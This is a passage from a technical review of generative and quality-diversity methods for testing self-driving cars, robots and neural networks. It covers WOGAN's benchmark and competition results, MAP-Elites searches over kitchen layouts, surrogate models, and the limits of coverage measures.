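| Benchmark | Numbers per test | Diversity: random | Diversity: WOGAN | Quantile scores: random | Quantile scores: WOGAN |
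|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car transmission, speed below 120 | 12 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.270 and 0.445 | 0.099 and 0.130 |
| F-16 fighter jet | 3 | 0.922 | 0.520 | 0.060 and 0.113 | 0.046 and 0.066 |
| Lane keeping, five curvatures | 5 | 0.166 | 0.131 | 0.647 and 0.905 | 0.295 and 0.681 |
| Lane keeping, nine curvatures | 9 | 0.366 | 0.307 | 0.473 and 0.739 | 0.267 and 0.590 |

WOGAN's tests came closer to failure on all 16 benchmarks. Their diversity barely changed on the transmission but fell sharply on the F-16. Each F-16 test sets the jet's roll, pitch and yaw at 4,040 feet, and the autopilot has to avoid the ground for 15 seconds. On this benchmark, WOGAN's 1,500 tests formed about 780 groups, compared with about 1,380 for random sampling. Diversity fell similarly on two other benchmarks with three numbers per test, from 0.996 to 0.663 on one and 0.576 on the other.

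Peltomäki and Porres attribute these falls to the small number of inputs. If the dangerous starting positions all lie in one small region, even a perfect generator would produce many similar tests. The F-16 score is therefore consistent with mode collapse but does not prove it.

The near-perfect scores are not strong evidence of variety. Two transmission tests count as similar only if all 12 of their numbers nearly match. By the researchers' formula, the chance of this for two random tests is 0.05¹², or about one in four quadrillion. A generator could therefore miss most kinds of failure and still score close to 1, as long as its tests were not near-copies of each other.

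The number of groups among the failing tests alone is more informative. In 300 lane-keeping tests with five curvatures, WOGAN's generators found an average of 7.7 groups of failures, compared with 5.3 for random sampling. With nine curvatures, the averages were 14.3 and 7.0. WOGAN therefore found more kinds of failure as well as more failures. But each generator had already used 300 simulations for training, and random sampling needs no training. With five curvatures, using those simulations to test more random roads might have found about as many groups. WOGAN's advantage was much larger for one of the transmission requirements, where it found about 451 groups and random sampling found 4.2.

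WOGAN did worse than random sampling on the AFC27 benchmark. Its generators found a failure in 42% of runs, compared with 90% for random sampling. Without the analyzer's filter, they found a failure in 96% of runs. The analyzer was inaccurate for tests very close to failure, so it discarded many of the tests the researchers wanted.

### How WOGAN did in competitions

Software testing workshops hold competitions that run rival tools under the same conditions. *SBST Tool Competition 2022* (Gambi, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which six tools generated roads for two driving agents. The agents were BeamNG.tech's own and Dave-2, a neural network that steers using camera images. Dave-2 drove more slowly but failed if just 10% of the car left the lane, compared with 85% for BeamNG.tech's agent.

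AmbieGen, which uses an evolutionary search, won the competition, and WOGAN came second. WOGAN caused the most failures in BeamNG.tech's agent, but many of them were alike. The organisers measured this similarity by placing each failure in a ten-by-ten grid, according to how many directions the road took near the failure and how much the car's steering varied.

The diversity of the failures made up 60% of the score. The share of valid roads and the speed of generating roads made up 20% each. Across both agents, AmbieGen scored 0.877, WOGAN 0.776 and FreneticV, a successor to Frenetic, 0.749. Speed contributed 0.296 to WOGAN's total and almost nothing to any other tool's. Without speed, WOGAN would have come third, with 0.480 to FreneticV's 0.747. A tester gains little from generating roads faster than the simulator can run them, and more than half of WOGAN's roads were invalid.

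WOGAN was weaker against Dave-2, finding only a few failures. One likely reason is that failures were rare for most of the tools, so a GAN that learns from failures and near misses would have few examples to train on.

WOGAN came third in the 2023 competition, according to *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (Biagiola, Peltomäki and colleagues, 2023). CRAG, which builds roads from combinations of lengths and curvatures, won. RIGAA, which combines reinforcement learning with evolutionary search, came second. In three hours, CRAG caused an average of 43.3 failures in BeamNG.tech's agent and 6.0 in Dave-2, compared with 22.8 and 0.4 for WOGAN. The organisers credit WOGAN's third place to its performance against Dave-2, but it averaged only 0.4 failures per run there, so they appear to have swapped the two agents' columns in the table of scores. The final ranking adds the two columns, so a swap would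 not change it.

The next year, WOGAN's developers entered a new competition to generate tests for PX4, an open-source drone autopilot. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Khatiri, Saurabh and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules. Each tool could place up to four boxes around a drone's planned route, provided that a safe path remained, and had 200 simulations for each of six missions. The drone failed a test if it hit a box or came within 1.5 metres of one. The organisers gave more points for closer approaches, fewer boxes and shorter flights, and deducted points for tests with nearly identical flight paths.

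WOGAN's drone version won with 53.69 points. TUMB, which uses a tree search to place the boxes, scored 52.00, and CAMBA, which alters earlier tests and places only two boxes, scored 41.11. The organisers' baseline, the best existing method, scored 9.67. This result is good evidence that WOGAN can be adapted to a different kind of machine.

However, the order of the top tools depended on a scoring rule. The organisers ran at most 20 tests from each tool for each mission and gave every remaining test half the average score, which rewarded tools that submitted many tests. A rough recalculation that counts only the tests that were run gives CAMBA about 27 points, WOGAN about 25 and TUMB about 14. Khatiri and colleagues planned to limit the number of tests in later editions so that they could run them all.

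The drone competitions have continued. *SBFT Tool Competition 2025 UAV Testing Track* (2025) compared two tools and a baseline on three missions. ICST, another software testing conference, held its own *Tool Competition* (2025), which included an entry from TUMB's developers. ICST (2026) lists drone contests at both SBFT and ICST that year.

The car competitions have moved on to selecting and prioritizing tests. In the contest described in *ICST Tool Competition 2025* (Birchler, Klikovits and colleagues, 2025), tools selected useful tests from an existing set. *SBFT Tool Competition 2026* (Aryan, Fulcini and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest with one entry, which prioritized tests and was compared with a random order. Neither contest compared ways of generating roads, so they provide no newer evidence of how well WOGAN performs with cars.

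### Does finding no failure mean that there are none?

Peltomäki and colleagues (2022) argue that WOGAN should eventually produce failing tests if similar tests have similar fitness and the first random tests are representative enough. If it produces none, they write, this "could be taken as an indication that faults do not exist".

The 2024 experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a GAN can learn to generate tests that a system fails. One requirement was that a car with the simulated transmission stay below 120 miles per hour for 30 seconds. Peltomäki and Porres drew 1,500 tests from each of 50 trained WOGAN generators, and the car met the requirement in every test. Yet at a 2023 competition, four other tools, including OGAN, found violations in all ten of their attempts, using no more than 1,500 tests per attempt.

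The F-16 results were similar. None of the 50 WOGAN generators produced a test in which the jet hit the ground, while OGAN found such a test in seven of ten attempts and a tool called ATheNA found one in all ten. Random sampling found one failing test in each of three runs out of 50, or about one in every 25,000 tests. WOGAN's tests still came closer to failure on average than random ones. A generator that concentrates on near misses in one region runs fewer tests in other regions, where the failures may be.

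An engineer also can't easily check whether the argument's two conditions hold. WOGAN treats the system under test as a black box, so the engineer sees how it behaved in each test but not whether its behaviour changes smoothly between tests. The first random tests are unlikely to represent a fault that affects one test in 25,000.

If a car drove 300 purely random roads without a failure, the calculation that RAND used for road miles would give 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1% of such roads. This result applies only to roads that the generator can describe, and it is little evidence of how well the tests cover real roads. The calculation doesn't work for WOGAN's tests, because WOGAN uses earlier results to choose them.

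Peltomäki and Porres (2025), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, are more cautious than the 2022 paper. They call falsification sound but not complete, meaning any violation it finds is genuine but it can miss faults. Different tools also miss different faults. OGAN broke the speed requirement every time but never broke another requirement, CC4. A tool called FORESEE broke CC4 in nine of ten attempts and the speed requirement in eight. An engineer whose WOGAN run finds nothing therefore has good reason to try other tools and include some random tests.

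## Can searching a GAN's latent space turn up unexpected behaviour?

WOGAN keeps retraining its generator as test results come in. A tester can instead train a GAN once and then search its latent space, the set of vectors it takes as input, for scenarios that make the system do something new. The best-documented attempt used kitchens from a video game. It exposed two failures that the researchers had not planned for, though one was in the simulated human rather than the robot under test. Its search method grew out of work on evolving robots, where researchers had found that rewarding success can be a poor way to produce robots that succeed.

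### Rewarding difference instead of success

Suppose a robot has to cross a maze, and a program scores it by how close it finishes to the exit. If a dead end lies beside the exit, the best-scoring robots drive into it and stay there. The correct route may first lead away from the exit, which lowers the score. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) proposed novelty search, which drops the score and rewards each candidate for behaving differently from earlier ones.

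The user first chooses how to describe behaviour in numbers, such as the robot's final position in the maze. The novelty of a candidate x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are the most similar behaviours among the current candidates and an archive of past ones. With k = 3, a robot that stops 2, 3 and 4 metres from its nearest neighbours has a novelty of 3. One that stops in a crowded dead end, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 metres from the others, has a novelty of 0.2. *Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that the original experiments squared these distances, which gives isolated behaviours even more weight. The most novel candidates become the parents of the next generation.

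Lehman and Stanley reported that novelty search did significantly better than search by score, both in the mazes and at making a two-legged robot walk. It also differs from trying every design because, according to *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012), many designs produce the same behaviour, so there are far fewer behaviours to explore than designs.

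A new behaviour can still be predictable. If each generation of robots stops a metre farther east than the last, a robot that stops another metre east is novel but hardly surprising. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis, 2017) describes a method that predicts the next generation's behaviour from earlier generations and rewards robots for departing from that prediction. In 60 randomly generated mazes, surprise search solved the task more often than novelty search and, on average, sooner.

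A tester instead keeps the robot fixed and varies the maze. Novelty search would then reward any maze that made the robot do something new, even something harmless. Quality diversity algorithms also measure quality, which a tester can define as how badly the system performs.

### One best scenario in each cell

The best-known quality diversity algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*. The user chooses a score and a few features, then divides each feature's range into intervals to form a grid called the archive. Each cell holds the best-scoring candidate found so far whose features fall within that cell's intervals.

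A tester could sort lane-keeping roads by their number of bends and by how much the car's steering varied, and score each road by the largest share of the car that left the lane. After a few random roads, the archive might look like this:

| | Steering varies little | Steering varies moderately | Steering varies a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two bends | 0.10 | 0.35 | empty |
| Three or more bends | 0.05 | empty | 0.90 |

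The algorithm then repeats one step. It picks a filled cell at random, makes an altered copy of the road in it and simulates the copy. The copy enters the archive if its own cell is empty or holds a road with a lower score. Three rounds might go as follows:

1. A copy of the 0.35 road lands in the same cell and scores 0.30, so the algorithm discards it.
2. A copy of the 0.90 road has gentler bends and scores only 0.20. It lands in the empty cell in the bottom row, so it stays.
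3. A copy of that 0.20 road loses one bend, but another becomes a hairpin. It scores 0.97 and fills the last empty cell.

A search for the highest score would have discarded the 0.20 road because it scored below 0.90, and might never have reached the hairpin. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, calls such intermediate candidates stepping stones. The algorithm is designed to maximise the sum of the scores in the archive, which here rises from 1.40 to 2.57.

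According to Mouret and Clune, some cells may stay empty, either because no candidate with those features exists or because the search failed to find one.

### Why the candidates resemble the training examples

Five curvatures are easy to alter, but a kitchen takes many more values to describe. In the study below, each kitchen is a grid of 15 by 10 tiles, and each tile can be one of eight types, such as floor, counter or stove. That allows about 2.9 × 10¹³⁵ layouts. Nearly all of them are jumbled, so a search that changed tiles directly would spend most of its time on unrealistic kitchens.

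A GAN trained on kitchens made by people turns 32 numbers into a layout. The search changes only these numbers, and the generator has learned to produce layouts like its training examples. The search can therefore favour extreme behaviour without a separate definition of what a kitchen looks like.

The generator does not guarantee this for every vector. It was trained on vectors drawn from a normal distribution, and in 32 dimensions most of those lie about 5.7 units from the origin. A search that moves much farther out may produce kitchens unlike any example. The generator also limits what the search can find. None of the eight tile types is a wet floor, so no vector can produce a kitchen in which the robot slips.

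### Kitchens for a human and a robot

Fontaine, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Environments in Human-Robot Coordination*, used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which a human and a robot have to deliver two soups as quickly as possible. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot one at a time, wait for it to cook, put it on a dish and carry it to a serving counter. The researchers trained a GAN on 77 layouts based on levels from the commercial games, plus mirror images of them, for a total of 308. Each round of the search then had four steps:

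1. Draw a vector from a bell-shaped distribution and run it through the generator to get a kitchen.
2. Repair the kitchen so that the team can complete the task.
3. Simulate the human and the robot cooking in it.
4. Put the kitchen in the archive if its cell is empty or it scores higher than the current occupant.

The search algorithm, CMA-ME, periodically shifts the bell-shaped distribution towards vectors that have filled new cells or improved old ones, whereas MAP-Elites alters its candidates in random directions.

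The repair is necessary because learning what kitchens look like doesn't ensure that a GAN generates usable ones. Its layouts often lacked a pot, contained two robots or had a stove that nobody could reach. Fontaine and colleagues fixed them with a mixed-integer program, a method that finds the best solution that satisfies a set of linear rules when some quantities must be whole numbers. The rules require exactly one human and one robot, and one or two each of pots, onion dispensers, dish dispensers and serving counters.

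To check that the human can reach everything, the program treats the human's tile as the source of an imaginary flow. Every floor tile and important object must receive one unit, and nothing may flow out of a counter or an appliance. If a solid row of counters cuts off the stove, no flow can reach it, so the layout is invalid. In a valid layout, the robot can also reach these objects unless the floor forms a single line, an exception the researchers found unimportant in large kitchens.

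The program picks the layout closest to the GAN's that obeys the rules. It counts each tile an object moves as 1 and each deletion as 20, so moving a pot three tiles is a much smaller change than removing it. This generate-and-repair approach lets the search look for poor teamwork without also having to look for usable kitchens.

Each experiment tested 10,000 kitchens and took 12 to 18 hours on 120 processors. In some experiments, the archive's axes were the differences between the robot and the human in ingredients handled, dishes handled and orders delivered. In another, the axes were the share of time both were moving and the time they spent stuck.

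The layout alone could change how the cooks divided the work. In one experiment, a single program planned both cooks' moves in advance. When the onions, pot, dishes and serving counter lay along a narrow corridor, whichever cook stood there did all the work, but the cooks shared it about equally when the same objects stood together in the open.

### Two failures nobody had planned

In other experiments, the robot had to guess which task the human was doing. It watched the human's steps, judged a task more likely when the human seemed to be approaching it, and chose its own task accordingly. The simulated human always pursued the most urgent task and ignored the robot. If the two got stuck, both moved randomly until they were free.

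To look for failures, Fontaine and colleagues ran each kitchen with this robot, which had to guess the human's current task, and with one that always knew it. They rewarded the difference in performance, so a high score meant that guessing had caused the trouble. Rewarding slow cooking alone could have favoured kitchens that were slow only because the onions were far from the pot.

In one kitchen, the simulated human picked up an onion just as the robot put the last onion in the pot. With no pot left to fill, the human walked to the full one anyway and waited there, blocking the robot. Nobody had considered this case when writing the human's rules. The failure is genuine, but the fault is in the simulated human. A real person holding a spare onion would probably put it down or step aside.

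In another kitchen, the robot and the human got stuck in a narrow corridor by an onion dispenser. The human needed a dish but made a random move back towards the onions. The robot inferred from this that the human wanted an onion, so it did not back up to let the human past. The fault is in the robot, because it estimates the human's goal from changes in distance and cannot discount an accidental step. A developer could fix this without knowing how often people make such steps, though the importance of the fix would depend on how often they do.

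### The same kitchens with real people

Twenty-seven people aged 20 to 30 then played the human's part online, using a keyboard. Each played in 12 kitchens in random order. In simulation, three of the kitchens had produced an even workload, three an uneven workload, three smooth teamwork and three poor teamwork.

As predicted, the workload gaps between human and robot were larger in the uneven kitchens for ingredients and orders, but the gap for dishes was not significantly larger. Both cooks moved at the same time for more of the task in the kitchens with smooth teamwork. The time spent stuck did not differ significantly, because people quickly gave way.

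The study is good evidence that a search with a crude simulated human can find kitchens that change how real people and a robot share work. It is weaker evidence that the failures found in simulation would also happen with real people. Both failures involved one cook blocking the other, and people were good at clearing such blockages, although some participants complained that the robot had blocked them.

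Fontaine and colleagues also tested how much the archive depended on the exact behaviour of the simulated human. They replaced some of the human's moves with random ones, ran the kitchens again and compared the new positions in the archive with the old ones. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if the kitchens stay in the same order along an axis and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The first three columns below come from the search for failures, and the last two from the search for different kinds of teamwork:

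| Random moves | Ingredients | Dishes | Orders | Both moving | Time stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| 20% | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Even with no added noise, the correlations are below 1 because random moves free stuck pairs. With one random move in ten, the ranking of kitchens by deliveries is already only moderately similar to the original. A kitchen's cell thus describes how one simulated person behaved there, and a tester relying on it should rerun the kitchen with several kinds of simulated person. The ranking by time stuck changed least at low noise, but real people showed no difference on that measure, so stability under random moves does not prove that a result will carry over to people.

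### What the GAN itself contributed

In an appendix, Fontaine and colleagues replaced parts of the method one at a time. One comparison kept the GAN and the repair but drew the vectors at random. In one run of each method, random sampling filled 563 cells of the teamwork archive after 10,000 kitchens, and CMA-ME filled 624. Over five runs of each, CMA-ME's advantage was statistically significant. The extra kitchens CMA-ME found included unusual ones with narrow corridors leading to dead ends. The gap was more visible after 50,000 kitchens.

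The guided search added about 11%, and the GAN with its repair program supplied most of the variety without guidance. The comparison measured filled cells, not failures, so it doesn't show whether random sampling would also have found the blocked pot and the misread step.

In the other comparison, the researchers removed the GAN and used MAP-Elites to change 20 random tiles at a time, repairing the results in the same way. They judged this version by two example kitchens, which had empty rooms and lacked the partial symmetry of the ones people had made. They report no count of filled cells or failures for it. This is evidence that the GAN made the kitchens look more like the training examples, but it doesn't show that the GAN helped to expose faults. Kitchens made from random tiles and then repaired were usable but cluttered, which is further evidence of the GAN's effect on appearance.

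That resemblance to the training examples still has some value, because a developer has more reason to fix a failure in a plausible kitchen than in a jumbled one. But the examples here were game levels, which designers had made to be fun and awkward, so a generated kitchen can resemble them without being realistic.

### Predicting behaviour before simulating it

Simulation takes up most of the computing time in such a search. *Deep Surrogate Assisted Generation of Environments* (Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues, 2022) reduces this time with a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts how an agent will behave in a new environment. An inner loop runs a quality diversity search using only these predictions. An outer loop simulates some of the resulting environments, stores the true results in the real archive and retrains the network on them.

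The method was tested on mazes, which the search altered directly, and on Super Mario Bros. levels, which a GAN generated from latent vectors. In the mazes, it took about 34,000 simulations to match what MAP-Elites achieved in 100,000. In Mario, it reached a chosen archive score in about 2,500 simulations, compared with 5,800 for CMA-ME.

A basic version of the surrogate needed 10,000 simulations for Mario, which was worse than using no surrogate. Two changes improved it. The network first predicted how often the agent would visit each tile, and then how the run would turn out. The outer loop also simulated a small, evenly spread selection of environments each time, which allowed about 220 rounds of retraining in the mazes instead of six or seven, so the network's errors could be corrected more often. Like WOGAN's analyzer, though, the surrogate may wrongly reject an interesting environment,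 which is then never simulated.

Drawing latent vectors at random produced hardly any variety in the Mario levels, although it had worked nearly as well as CMA-ME for the kitchens. How much a guided search helps therefore depends on the generator and the behaviour the tester wants to vary.

The more surprising behaviour came from the mazes, which didn't involve a GAN. The trained agent got stuck in the top half of a maze with very few walls and ran out of time, yet it reached the goal in a maze full of dead ends. A person choosing mazes by how hard they looked would probably have expected the opposite.

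### Later searches without a GAN

*Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (2023) extended the method to people working with robot arms. The search chose object positions and a simulated person's habits directly, so it did not need a GAN. In one failure Nikolaidis describes, the person moved too quickly for the robot to work out where they were going, and both went to the same object. In another, the robot guessed correctly, but the arrangement of objects forced its arm towards its joint limits and it had to plan again.

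This work also dealt with a problem that affects any search for failures. If every failed run gets the same score, a second failure in a filled cell improves nothing, and the search has no reason to look further there. An algorithm called CMA-MAE gives each cell a threshold t that rises gradually, according to

t ← (1 − α)t + αf,

where f is the new candidate's score and α is between 0 and 1. The reward for a candidate is f − t. If α is 0.5 and five candidates in a row score 100 in the same cell, their rewards are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25. With an ordinary archive, they would be 100 and then zero four times. The search can therefore explore a promising region for longer, but it still moves on to less visited cells in the end.

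In *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, Esquerre-Pourtère, Kim and Park (2025) used CMA-MAE to test walking robots in simulation. They built each terrain from eight smooth bumps or hollows, described by 64 numbers in all. The axes of their archive were types of failure, such as stumbling, heading in the wrong direction or hitting the ground with the pelvis. They ran the robot 20 times on each terrain and lowered the score if the results varied, so that the archive would favour reproducible failures.

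The search produced 930 terrains for a two-legged robot called Cassie. One revealed that Cassie always veered to one side on a narrow platform, but only if the platform had a particular width. Esquerre-Pourtère and colleagues had not expected this and doubt that handmade terrains would have revealed it. However, some of the terrains may be impossible for a robot to cross, and the researchers say that some are unrealistic. The repair program and the GAN addressed these two problems in the kitchens.

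Training on the generated terrains helped Cassie more than the same amount of extra training on handmade terrains. Its success rate was 95.7% versus 74.3% on generated terrains that it had not trained on, and 99.0% versus 92.8% on difficult random terrains.

Costales and Nikolaidis (2024), in *Enabling Adaptive Agent Training in Open-Ended Simulators by Targeting Diversity*, used quality diversity only to create training tasks. Their method, DIVA, is meant for simulators whose settings rarely produce variety when chosen at random. For example, DIVA evolved tracks with many curves in a racing game where random settings produced few. DIVA does not use a GAN, though Costales and Nikolaidis suggest searching the latent space of a neural generator in future work.

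The newest study in this line, *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tests robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Its method, Q-DEG, varies 25 numbers, including the positions of objects, the camera and the light. It uses the repair program from the kitchen study but not the GAN. If the instruction is to pick up the bowl next to the plate and a candidate environment puts them far apart, the program moves them next to each other.

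The researchers compared Q-DEG with random variation and with a search that rewarded only failure. The failure-only search found about as many useful scenes for two of the three robot models, but its scenes clustered around a few arrangements. For the most robust model, Q-DEG found more. They then trained each model further on its own successful runs in the scenes from each method. The average success rates, across the standard tasks and new difficult scenes from all three methods, were:

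| Robot model | Before | Random variation | Failure-only search | Q-DEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 52.2% | 49.4% | 45.5% | 56.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 61.4% | 70.1% | 64.8% | 79.2% |
| π0.5 | 67.2% | 68.7% | 79.1% | 80.9% |

This is some of the best evidence that variety is worth searching for, because the alternatives used the same settings, the same repair and the same number of simulations. But Q-DEG scores a scene zero if the robot fails all four attempts, since it needs at least one success to learn from. A tester would have to change this rule because it discards the most reliable failures along with the impossible scenes.

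Of these later studies, only the Mario half of Bhatt and colleagues' work searches a GAN. A likely reason is that a scene described by 25 or 64 meaningful numbers, unlike a kitchen of 150 tiles, doesn't need a network to compress it. Researchers still search GANs this way for other purposes, such as creating varied images in *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (2026).

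### Who chooses the axes?

In nearly all of this work, a person decides which differences count. *Agent Spaces* argues that this subjectivity undermines novelty search, while Lehman and Stanley accept that people must define behaviour by hand for each problem. Surprise search has the same limitation because it predicts behaviours that the user has chosen to measure. Fontaine and colleagues list the need for human input on the axes as a limitation of the kitchen study.

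The objection matters because an archive keeps only one scenario per cell. If the blocked pot and the misread step had both happened in kitchens where the robot and the human did equal amounts of work, they would have fallen in the same cell, and the search would have discarded the failure with the lower score. An axis that recorded who was blocking whom would have kept both, but a tester would need to suspect such a problem before adding that axis.

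The search can, however, find behaviour that its axes don't describe. No axis of the kitchen archive referred to spare onions or random steps. The axes for the walking robot included errors in heading, but nobody had set the search to look for a platform of a certain width. The axes determine which differences the search preserves, but unexpected behaviour can still appear within a cell.

Adding every axis that might matter doesn't solve the problem. With ten intervals per axis, two axes give 100 cells and six give a million. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) warns that novelty search can perform poorly when the space of behaviours is vast or includes dimensions unrelated to the task, because it can keep finding differences that don't matter.

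Some researchers have tried to automate the choice. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) learns the space of behaviours instead of relying on prior knowledge of the task. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) samples many candidate scores and axes so that no expert has to design them. Both aim to teach skills to robots rather than to test the robots.

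Q-DEG applies the idea to testing. It records the activity inside the robot's model just before the robot chooses its first action, and reduces this to the two directions in which the activity varies most. Two scenes that look different to a person but produce nearly the same activity then share a cell, so the axes reflect differences in how the model responds. The two directions capture only about half of the variation, and they describe the model's response to the opening view, not what the arm does afterwards. They are also harder to interpret. An engineer can easily see that the robot made all the deliveries in one kitchen, but has to inspect the scenes in two of Q-DEG's cells to find out how they differ.

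## How can one tell how much of the scenario space has been covered?

A tester who reports good coverage may be making any of three claims. The weakest is that the tests differ substantially from one another. A stronger claim is that they fill a defined space, such as every combination of road and weather on a list. The strongest is that little risk remains once the system is in use. Evidence for one claim may provide little support for the others. A thousand varied tests can still leave out snow, and a car that passes a test for every listed combination can still crash because of a factor the list omits.

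### Measuring spread

The simplest measure of spread is the average distance between pairs of tests. Suppose the tests are cut-ins in which only the starting distance between the cars varies, from 5 to 65 metres. A large set with evenly spaced starting distances has an average pairwise difference of about 20 metres. If half the tests start at 5 metres and half at 65, the average rises to about 30 metres, although the set contains only two different tests. Counting groups of similar tests, as WOGAN's diversity score does, avoids this error.

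A tester also has to decide what to compare. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* distinguishes input diversity, which depends only on the tests, from behavioural diversity, which also depends on what the system did. Roads of very different shapes have high input diversity, but if the car steers gently along all of them, their behavioural diversity is low.

### Measuring how full a space is

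A tester can define a scenario space by listing its parameters and a few values for each. For example, the parameters might be weather (dry, rain or snow), light (day, dusk or night), road (motorway, country road or city street) and event (cut-in, hard braking or pedestrian). These allow 81 full combinations and 54 pairs of values, such as rain at night. Nine well-chosen tests can include every pair, so the tester could truthfully report 100% coverage of pairs. But the same nine tests include only a third of the 108 possible triples, so they may well miss a failure that occurs only when a pedestrian appears in rain at night.

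Counting filled cells in a grid, such as the archive of MAP-Elites, has a similar weakness, because the percentage depends on the size of the cells. If a tester divides each of the five curvatures in the lane-keeping test into three intervals, the grid has 243 cells, and 243 roads could fill it. With ten intervals per curvature, the grid has 100,000 cells, and the same roads would fill at most 0.24% of them. The tester may also not know which empty cells are impossible to fill.

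When the space is a set of recordings, testers can borrow two measures from research on generative models. Precision is the share of generated examples that lie close to real ones, and recall is the share of real examples that lie close to generated ones. If half of the recorded cut-ins come from the left and half from the right, a generator that makes perfect cut-ins from the right and none from the left has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. But recall gives every recording the same weight, so if dangerous cut-ins make up one recording in 10,000, a generator that never produces one can still have a recall of 0.9999. Testers also can't use either measure to find events that are missing from the recordings.

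### How invalid images inflated neuron coverage

Neuron coverage treats the neurons inside the system under test as the space to cover. It is the share of those neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test. The idea comes from code coverage, the share of a program's statements that a set of tests runs. Nonsense input usually exercises little of an ordinary program beyond the separate block of code that checks input, but most neural networks have no such block and process nonsense with largely the same neurons as a proper image.

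Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, examined how this affects coverage. They used three test-image generators, DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic, on eight digit-recognition networks, four for handwritten digits and four for digits in photographs of natural scenes.

To decide which images were valid, the researchers trained a variational autoencoder (VAE) on the same data as the networks. A VAE compresses an image into a region of latent space and estimates how probable the original image is, given that region. Images unlike the training data should get a low probability. Dola and colleagues set the cut-off by comparing digits with pictures of other things, such as clothes. With that cut-off, the VAE misclassified no more than about 6% of either kind.

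On average, 42% of the generated tests were invalid. All of DeepConcolic's tests were invalid. DeepXplore's share depended on how it altered the images. On handwritten digits, more than 90% of the images were invalid with its occlusion setting and fewer than 1% with its blackout setting.

The smallest network had 52 neurons. A hundred valid images from DeepXplore activated 36 of them (69%), and adding a hundred invalid images raised the total to 42 (81%). Some of this rise may come from doubling the number of tests. With DLFuzz, a hundred valid images activated 24 neurons and a hundred invalid ones activated 23, so an engineer could not have told the two sets apart by their scores.

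More detailed measures did not solve the problem. One of them, k-multisection coverage, divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into sections, here 100, and counts how many sections the tests reach. On a network with 148 neurons, DeepXplore's valid images reached 7.1% of the sections and its invalid images reached 62%. Another measure, neuron boundary coverage, counts outputs outside the training range, so strange images tend to score higher.

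Across all networks, programs and measures, the invalid tests matched or exceeded the coverage of the valid ones in 72% of comparisons. This overstates the problem somewhat, because a third of the comparisons involved DeepConcolic, which had no valid tests. Without those comparisons, the share is a little under 60%.

Dola and colleagues then added the VAE to DeepXplore. The original program changes an image step by step to activate more neurons and make the networks disagree. The new version also favours changes that make the image more probable according to the VAE, and it keeps an image only if it passes the cut-off. From the same 200 starting images per network, the new version produced more than five times as many valid tests for handwritten digits as DeepXplore with a filter applied afterwards, and 1.6 times as many for photographed digits. The valid tests achieved equal or higher neuron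 coverage on all eight networks, and each took less than half as long to generate.

The new version kept only tests that the VAE classified as valid, but another model might have classified some of them as invalid. When the researchers repeated the first experiment with a different generative model, PixelCNN++, it classified all of DLFuzz's handwritten digits as invalid. The VAE had rejected 36% to 46% of them for three of the networks and under 1% for the fourth. Asking people whether the images are valid would provide a separate check.

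Complicated images pose another problem. Dola and colleagues note that a VAE trained on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, can give higher probabilities to photographs of digits than to images like those it was trained on. They chose datasets that avoid this, but a tester working with street scenes may not be able to. A filter of this type can also remove the images a tester most wants. For example, it may reject a realistic picture of a load falling off a lorry if no training image shows one.

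### Does better coverage find more faults?

Neuron coverage was a poor guide to validity in these experiments, but it may still have been useful for finding faults. Newer evidence on other measures is mixed. In the 2024 experiments with WOGAN, the diversity of all the tests was a poor guide to the variety of failures among them. WOGAN's tests of a car's speed limit had a nearly perfect diversity score but never exposed the violations that other tools found. On lane-keeping roads, random sampling scored higher than WOGAN for diversity but found fewer groups of failures.

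The 2026 study of Q-DEG is more encouraging. Q-DEG's grid, like neuron coverage, reflects activity inside the network. Training on Q-DEG's scenes helped all three robot models more than training on scenes from a search that rewarded only failure. This supports using a grid to guide a search, but it does not show that a robot tested in 80% of the cells is safer than one tested in 60%.

### What the description leaves out

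Even a full grid covers only the scenarios that its parameters can describe. On the grid of 100,000 lane-keeping cells, roughly half of the roads would be valid, and testing one road in each valid cell would take about 11 days at 20 seconds per simulation. Those roads would all consist of five 15-unit stretches on flat grass, with no hills, junctions, parked cars or narrowing lanes. The tests would also miss a fault that makes a car drift out of its lane only after a kilometre.

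If a tester added one of ten possible slopes to each stretch, the grid would have ten billion cells, and filling the valid half would take about 3,000 years at the same pace. In practice, describing scenarios in more detail means testing a smaller fraction of the grid, so a better set of tests can have a lower coverage percentage.

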